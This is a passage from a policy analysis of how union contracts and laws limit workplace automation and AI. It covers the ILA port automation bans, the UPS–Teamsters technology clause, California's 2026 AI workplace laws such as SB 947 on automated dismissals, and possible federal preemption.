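The ban on full automation, the ban on remote ship cranes and the general promise to protect the workforce all apply "during the term" of the contract, which ends on September 30, 2030. The pay scale for newer workers, however, continues "in extensions of this Master Contract and subsequent Master Contracts". An employer could cite this difference as a sign that the bans were meant to end.

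Most contract terms legally stay in force while the two sides negotiate a new contract, but a promise that sets its own end date would have weaker protection. The union would probably rely less on the law than on its members' right to strike, which returns when the contract expires. Members went on strike in 2024 as soon as the previous contract expired.

An operator would also struggle to exploit a short gap between contracts. Some port officials told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, so an operator that invested in 2030 would need the union's cooperation through two or three more contracts. The long payback period also makes the present deal less valuable to employers, because they can't know whether the rules for a crane they buy now will last for half its working life.

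No formal change to the 2025 terms appears to have followed. The Federal Maritime Commission's page for the agreement, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, lists the settlement filed on March 18, 2025 as the most recent amendment.

### The case that such clauses hold ports back

Port employers argue that most East and Gulf Coast ports have no spare land, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking it more densely. The rail-mounted cranes can stack containers nine across, compared with six for the usual cranes on rubber tyres. USMX cites a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers a year with traditional equipment. After it adopted the new cranes, its volume nearly doubled and its daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200. More cargo also means larger royalty payments to workers.

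If those figures are right, each container took about as much labour after the change as before. The example so far supports the claim that denser terminals can create jobs, but it is undated and does not separate the effect of the cranes from the growth in trade. At the automated terminals on the West Coast, by contrast, the labour needed for each container fell sharply.

Dennis Daggett replies that manufacturers could build cranes for human operators that stack containers just as densely. The contract more or less follows this approach, letting terminals use the cranes to "densify and grow" while keeping a person in control of them. Employers get the extra capacity but give up part of the saving on labour.

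That saving can be large. Four people can control all 48 yard cranes at Long Beach Container Terminal. Under the ILA's minimum, a terminal with 48 new cranes would need 48 operators whenever it served ships and trucks at the same time. The extra 44 would cost about $19,000 in basic pay for an eight-hour shift, or $9.5 million over 500 such shifts a year. If the terminal handled 1.5 million containers a year, that would add about $6 per container, before overtime and benefits. This would matter to a terminal competing with a neighbour for the same ships, but it is small compared with the price of sending a container across an ocean, which is often thousands of dollars.

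Unions seem to slow adoption. A few operators told GAO they had avoided automated equipment because they expected union resistance or worried about their workers. In June 2023, four of the ten largest American ports used automated cargo-handling equipment, compared with nine of the ten foreign ports GAO chose from among the world's largest. But the foreign ports were also busier. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers' worth of cargo a year to recover the cost of automating, more than most American ports handle. Foreign ports also move more cargo from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks, and some European ports are short of workers.

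Slower adoption harms ports only if automation would have made them work better, and the evidence that it would have is weak. GAO searched for studies published since 2018 and found too few to draw broad conclusions. It also asked for data on the effects of automation, but none were available, so it had to rely on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators and others, including two unions. Only four of ten foreign ports took part.

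Most of those interviewed said automation could increase capacity, and most also said that simpler systems, such as automated gates, had improved performance. They disagreed about larger equipment. Two operators found that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, contrary to their expectations. Another said that automating had doubled its capacity and made its terminal the most productive in the country, although the machines broke down more often. That operator had spent ten years rebuilding the terminal, which gave it a reason to judge the result favorably. Several said automation had improved safety. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes and none in the months since.

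The International Transport Forum's 2021 study of ports around the world counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of global capacity, and found them "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts" (Hansa 2021). A port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more. Baertlein summarises another of the study's points, that fixed machinery can't be scaled up and down with cargo volumes as a human workforce can. This would matter at the ports of New York and Los Angeles, where volumes swing widely.

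The comparison doesn't show what automation does to a given terminal. Operators choose to automate, often where land is scarce or wages are high, and those terminals might have performed worse without it. The study is also five years old, and control software has improved since. By contrast, *Container terminal automation* surveyed senior managers at automated terminals and found that most of the benefits each operator had expected appeared once the terminal was running, though these managers were judging their own companies' investments. Both findings can be true, because a terminal can cut its wage bill or reduce injuries without unloading ships any faster.

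Critics of American ports often cite international rankings. The World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2025*, published with S&P Global in June 2026, compares more than 400 ports by the total time ships spend in them. Seven of the top ten ports were Chinese, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *World Bank says Chinese ports are by far the most efficient*. Lori-Ann LaRocco reported that Philadelphia was the only American port in the top 50.

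Philadelphia is an ILA port, under the same bans as the rest of the coast. Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the West Coast union accepts robotic terminals, did not make the top 50. If union limits on automation explained the poor American showing, the two Californian ports would probably rank above Philadelphia. The ranking is still only weak evidence in the union's favour, because Philadelphia is much smaller than either Californian port, and congestion, storms and rerouted ships all affect how long a vessel waits. The World Bank also warns against attributing changes in the scores to a port's performance alone.

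The index is also a poor test of yard cranes in particular, because it measures ships' time in port, while the main advantage claimed for the cranes is that they fit more containers on the same land. A port could add a lot of capacity without rising in the ranking, or rise by other means. Port executives and unions described two to Baertlein: sharing data on incoming cargo so that staffing matches demand, and using ship cranes that lift two containers at once.

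Better evidence on labour may exist by the time the contract expires. Since October 2025 the contract has required every port to supply records of its workforce, hours and wages to a joint database. A committee of four union and four employer members decides who may see the records, so both sides could enter the 2030 talks with figures that nobody outside the industry can check.

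## Workers outside these contracts, 2023 to 2026: where bargaining stops and law begins

The East Coast dockworkers' ban on unattended machines is hard for a shipping line to avoid, because their contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas. Most American unions represent a much smaller part of their industry, so an employer that accepts limits on AI may have to compete with companies that have accepted none. Workers at those companies have only the protection the law gives them. In California that protection grew in autumn 2026, when the state began to write into law some of the human roles that unions had bargained for.

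### Who has a contract

Unions represented 16.5 million American employees in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The 16.5 million include 1.8 million people who have a union contract but do not belong to the union. Nearly half of all represented employees work for government, where coverage is 36.4%, compared with 6.8% in the private sector.

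Union contracts cover few workers in much of the work that AI can already do. Economists measure an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could perform or greatly speed up. Rankings of exposure to language models usually put programming, office, finance, sales and legal work near the top and manual trades near the bottom. AI may make workers in highly exposed jobs more productive, so high exposure does not mean that those jobs will disappear.

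| Occupation | Employees, 2025 | Represented by a union |
|---|---|---|
| Education, training and library | 9.4 million | 35.9% |
| Transportation and material moving | 11.1 million | 14.1% |
| Health care practitioners and technicians | 9.8 million | 13.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 15.8 million | 9.9% |
| Legal | 1.6 million | 8.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.4 million | 7.6% |
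| Business and financial operations | 9.1 million | 5.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 million | 4.4% |
| Sales | 12.2 million | 3.1% |

Unions represent 6.4% of the roughly 45 million people in office, legal, business, computer and sales occupations. Teachers are an exception. Language models can do a fair amount of their work, but more than a third of them have a union contract. The industries with the best-known AI clauses are small. Unions represent about 51,000 employees in film and sound recording and 13,000 in publishing, though both estimates are based on few survey responses and exclude the self-employed.

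Many contracts also have no AI terms. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 38% of union members reported a provision on automated management or surveillance. If that share held for all 14.7 million members, such provisions would cover about 5.6 million people, or fewer than 4% of American employees.

New workers may need protection most, because job guarantees usually cover only current staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) cites research by Revelio Labs, a labour-market analytics company, that found outsized losses of entry-level jobs in industries more exposed to AI.

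### How work leaves a contract

A union has some leverage when an employer sends its members' work to an outside vendor, but almost none when a customer takes the work elsewhere. With the employer, it can negotiate limits on subcontracting, and under *Fibreboard* it may be able to demand bargaining over the decision.

Suppose a unionised call-centre company answers the phones for a bank, and its union contract forbids replacing staff with AI. The bank switches to a cheaper vendor whose AI agent answers every call. The union has no grievance against either company, because the call-centre company has not broken the contract and the vendor is not a party to it. Federal law also restricts the union's power to picket the bank, because the bank does not employ the union's members.

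A new company may not employ anyone in the occupation it automates. A robotaxi company has engineers, mechanics and remote support staff, but no taxi drivers who could vote for a union and bargain over the automation of their work. Proposals to widen bargaining rights would help little in such cases, because the people with the most at stake work elsewhere.

### What UPS promised the Teamsters

The Teamsters represent about 340,000 workers at the parcel company UPS, including drivers. During the 2023 talks, the union's president, Sean O'Brien, told members that "very loose language" in earlier terms had let the company introduce technology without negotiating. FreightWaves' *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies* described the new terms as requiring the company to bargain first.

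The union made much the same claim to its members. In its contract summary, Teamsters (2023) wrote that, before the contract expired, UPS could not introduce drones, driverless vehicles, platooning or shifting "without bargaining on such technology with the union". Platooning means running trucks close together with their controls electronically linked, and shifting means moving trailers around a yard.

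The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), as provisionally agreed in July 2023, is weaker than the summary. It excludes these technologies for the term of the contract, but the same sentence lets UPS introduce them if it gives the union's national negotiators six months' notice and bargains over "the effects of any such change". If the two sides can't agree, the matter goes to the national grievance procedure.

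The union could argue that the clause's opening words would mean nothing if UPS could deploy driverless vans after six months of talks about severance. UPS could reply that a contract wouldn't include a procedure for introducing something it forbids. UPS has the better argument on the wording, so this is a notice-and-bargain clause with an unusually long notice period. The clause sets no fixed penalty for a breach and expires with the contract on July 31, 2028.

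For other technology that changes members' work or reduces their number, UPS must send the union details at least 45 days before a meeting. Except in an emergency, UPS may not introduce the technology until after that meeting. If the technology creates work that replaces members' existing work, UPS must give members the new work and any training they need. If UPS ran driverless vans and paid people to watch them from a control room, the Teamsters would have a good claim to those jobs. But one person might watch many vans, so the clause could keep the union in the operation while most of the driving jobs disappeared.

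UPS can also shrink its workforce without new technology. In an April 2026 settlement with the Teamsters, it agreed to cap a buyout program at 7,500 drivers and offer no further severance program before the contract expires, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026).

None of these terms applies to UPS's competitors. Suppose a retailer sends 1,000 parcels a day through UPS and each driver delivers 150. If the retailer switches to a cheaper rival with driverless vans, UPS has work for nearly seven fewer drivers, and nobody has to give the union six months' notice. The more UPS pays to keep its drivers, the easier it is for the rival to undercut it.

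### Bills to put a person in the truck

A state law can bind companies without a union contract, so the Teamsters asked legislatures to require human operators. In 2023 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill (AB) 316 by large majorities. The bill would have required a trained person aboard any driverless vehicle over 10,000 pounds on public roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying the state's motor vehicle department already had the power to regulate such trucks. A year later he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286.

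A narrower bill, AB 33, introduced for the 2025–2026 session, concerned driverless deliveries to homes and businesses. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed five AI bills backed by the state's union federation, three of which the Teamsters had co-sponsored. None of the five required a driver in any vehicle. The laws limit how an employer may watch or discipline a driver, but an employer can still replace the driver.

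A 2024 Kentucky law opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles but required a human driver in those over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026. In Texas, which had no such rule, the company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

Supporters of human-operator laws argue that a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, needs a long distance to stop and may meet situations its software has never encountered. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco in October 2023 supports their concern about unusual events. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realised she was under the car.

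Opponents reply that human drivers get tired and distracted and cause most crashes. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published data showing that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Those are company figures for cars on city streets, so they are weaker evidence about heavy trucks on highways.

A person who only watches may also fail to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator's job was to monitor the system and take over when needed, much like the operator AB 316 would have required. As with nurses and clinical software, a law that requires a person to be present can't ensure that they notice a rare error.

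Driverless trucks could save time as well as wages. Suppose a truck travels 1,000 miles at an average of 50 miles an hour, with a driver who costs $35 an hour. The 20 hours of driving cost $700. Federal rules generally allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, so the trip takes at least 30 hours, while a driverless truck could finish it in about 20. If the truck carries 40,000 pounds of goods, the driver adds less than two cents a pound. Most shoppers would barely notice that, but a trucking company with thin margins could lose customers over it.

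On this evidence, the safety case for a permanent human-operator rule looks weak. The safety case is stronger for a temporary rule on heavy trucks, with a review once there is enough crash data. The case for protecting drivers' livelihoods doesn't depend on whether drivers are safer than software, and a law could protect those livelihoods more directly through pay, retraining or slower deployment.

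### A person must check the dismissal

Senate Bill (SB) 947 is the most important of the laws Newsom signed on September 30 for workers managed by software. He had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, the bill's author rewrote it to meet Newsom's objections, including one to SB 7's "unfocused" notification rules.

Starting July 1, 2027, the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the output of an automated decision system, such as software that scores workers' productivity. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system in this way and give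 the name or contact details of someone to ask. The worker can request a description of the data the system used.

If warehouse software flags a worker as too slow and recommends dismissal, a manager could talk to the worker's supervisor and learn that a conveyor kept breaking down. But the law also lets the manager corroborate the decision with the same scanning data the software used, which would show only that the worker was slow. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for an "independent investigation". The final version is more specific than Politico's undefined "oversight", but a manager could still comply without learning about the conveyor.

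The law applies to public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). It covers only employees, though earlier drafts also protected independent contractors, including app-based drivers whose accounts a platform deactivates. It does not regulate how employers use software to hire people, set their schedules or assign their work, except where that use would break another law.

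Enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, since legislators also removed workers' right to sue. The penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 40 people would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted once, which is less than many companies would save by skipping the reviews. Reinstatement, which CDF lists among the possible remedies, would deter employers more. The law also makes cases easier to prove. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules.

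A union can waive the whole law in its contract if the waiver is explicit and the contract sets pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law does not specify how strong that protection must be, so a well-organised union could replace the law with stricter terms, while a weak one might accept weaker protection in exchange for a raise.

### Layoff notices, emotions and customer service

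Three of the other new state laws, *SB 951* (2026), *AB 1883* (2026) and *AB 1609* (2026), regulate AI at work in very different ways. Their final texts are on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation.

| Law | What it requires | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951 | Layoff notices must identify the jobs and tasks that AI is replacing | Sites with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more within 30 days, close or move far away | Existing penalty of up to $500 a day for missing notice |
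| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system | Employees of public and private employers | Labor Commissioner or prosecutors, up to $500 per violation |
| AB 1609 | Customers who ask for a person must be able to reach one | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Prosecutors, up to $5,000 and then $10,000 per violation |

SB 951 changes what an employer must disclose but keeps the notice period at 60 days. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, describes a much stronger first version that would have required 90 days' notice whenever AI eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce. Under the final law, a company that replaces 49 people in a month need not file a notice unless it is also closing or moving the site. A company that replaces more can avoid the extra disclosure by attributing the layoffs to weak sales, and the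 state would have to show that AI was a substantial cause.

For people who never get hired, the law requires only research. By January 2028 the state's employment department must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring. The report may include recommendations on a public notice for employers that permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI.

AB 1883 bans a type of surveillance even if a person reviews the results. Its sponsors gave up workers' right to sue here too, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A companion law, AB 1331, generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

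AB 1609, which Newsom signed two days before the others, is meant to help customers reach a person. During business hours, a large company must make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes of their request, or offer them an appointment within one business day. CWA, the communications workers' union, sponsored the bill and expects it to protect members' customer service jobs.

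The law may protect only a small share of these jobs. Suppose a company gets 10,000 customer enquiries a day, and each takes a person ten minutes to answer. That takes about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. If AI handles everyone except the 5% who ask for a person, the company needs only 11 people. They can also be contractors in another country, because the law doesn't require the person who answers to be an employee or a Californian.

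Other laws reserve particular work for people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists AB 1979, which requires licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical care. The law, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, gives nurses without a union the kind of authority that others had bargained for. SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), lawyers may no longer hand core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI.

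The laws on faculty and schools come closest to guaranteeing a human role across a whole occupation. Unions of teachers and faculty sponsored them, and education is already the most unionised field in the country. Programmers and bookkeepers, who mostly have no union to sponsor a bill, got no comparable law. Legislation can cover non-union workers, but unions strongly influenced which workers it covered first.

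### A federal framework that could override the states

In March 2026, before these bills became law, President Trump published a framework for federal AI policy. He called on Congress to override state AI regulations and to speed up permits for data centres. The framework also proposed protecting people against unauthorised digital replicas of their voice or likeness, which could help performers without a union contract. According to Bloomberg Government, the framework left out protections for workplace safety and against discrimination by AI.

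The framework does not bind the states unless Congress acts on it, and Bloomberg Government judged in April that legislation was unlikely soon because majorities in Congress were narrow. The effect of any such law on California's rules would depend on its wording. A law that overrode state regulation of AI models might leave the rules on dismissal in place, while one that covered every use of AI could cancel SB 947 before or after it took effect.

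Union contracts would be safer from a federal law that blocked only state regulations, since they are private agreements. UPS agreed in 2023 not to discipline workers based solely on technology, which is close to SB 947's main rule. Such a federal law could end that protection for warehouse workers in California, while UPS employees would keep theirs under the contract.

Some in Congress want the opposite, and CWA supports two of their bills. The No Robot Bosses Act would require human review of such decisions nationwide, and the Keep Call Centers in America Act has sponsors from both parties. Lauren McFerran, who now leads the AFL-CIO's technology institute, described federal progress to Axios as "baby steps".

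### The same rule in a contract and a statute

The UPS rule on discipline and SB 947 make it possible to compare a contract with a law on nearly the same subject.

| | UPS contract | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | UPS workers in the union's bargaining unit, across the country | Employees of almost any employer, in California only |
| Detail | Fits one company's work, alongside terms on drones, driverless vehicles and platooning | One general rule for every industry, with a set procedure for review and notice |
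| Revision | In 2028, or earlier if both sides agree | In any legislative session |
| Enforcement | The union files a grievance | The Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor brings a case |
| Exposure to repeal | Neither side can withdraw it alone, but it expires | No expiry date, but the legislature can repeal it and Congress can override it |

Contracts sometimes adapt faster than laws, but not always. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 and signed its replacement the next year, while the UPS terms are fixed for five years unless both sides reopen them. But legislators can leave a law unchanged for decades. The main federal law on layoff notices dates from 1988, and Axios notes that its drafters had mass factory closures in mind.

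Contracts have a clearer advantage in enforcement. A UPS driver can take a complaint to a union official who knows the depot and has an interest in pursuing it, while a non-union worker must persuade a state agency with many other cases to act. But the agency can investigate an employer even if no worker dares to complain, and SB 947 forbids retaliation against those who do.

Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild told Axios that the only meaningful limits on workplace AI come from "the bargaining table". California's new rules made that claim harder to defend in September 2026, though most have yet to take effect and contracts have already changed what some employers do. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, is more doubtful about relying on contracts. Without a law, she told Bloomberg Government, "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court". Coverage figures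 support her doubts about how many workers contracts can reach, since only about a tenth of American workers have a union.

The two approaches can also build on each other. Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, argues that gains in contracts create political pressure to extend them to other workers. The Teamsters won the rule on discipline at UPS in 2023 and co-sponsored SB 947 three years later, which fits her account. The contract gave supporters an example of a large employer that had accepted the rule, though the sequence doesn't prove that the contract led to the law. European workers generally depend less on this route because statutes already give many of them rights to information or consultation.

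Business groups object that such rules, wherever they come from, preserve old ways of working at customers' expense. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed SB 947 and SB 951 over compliance costs and penalties. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026) opposed an early draft of AB 1609 because it gave customers a right to human service by phone with holds of at most five minutes. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. Legislators then raised the limit to 15 minutes, allowed appointments instead and required only a good-faith effort.

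The objection is strongest against a rule that requires a person regardless of what the machine can do, such as a permanent operator in every truck. Customers would keep paying for that person even if driverless trucks proved safer. The objection is much weaker against a rule that requires notice or a check on dismissals, because the employer can still change how the work is done. AB 1609 falls in between, because it keeps some people answering customers but lets other customers use the chatbot.

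Who pays also depends on how widely the rule applies. If only UPS has to keep its drivers, it must absorb the cost or lose parcels to companies that don't use drivers. If a state requires a driver in every delivery van, all the companies there can pass the cost on to customers through higher prices.
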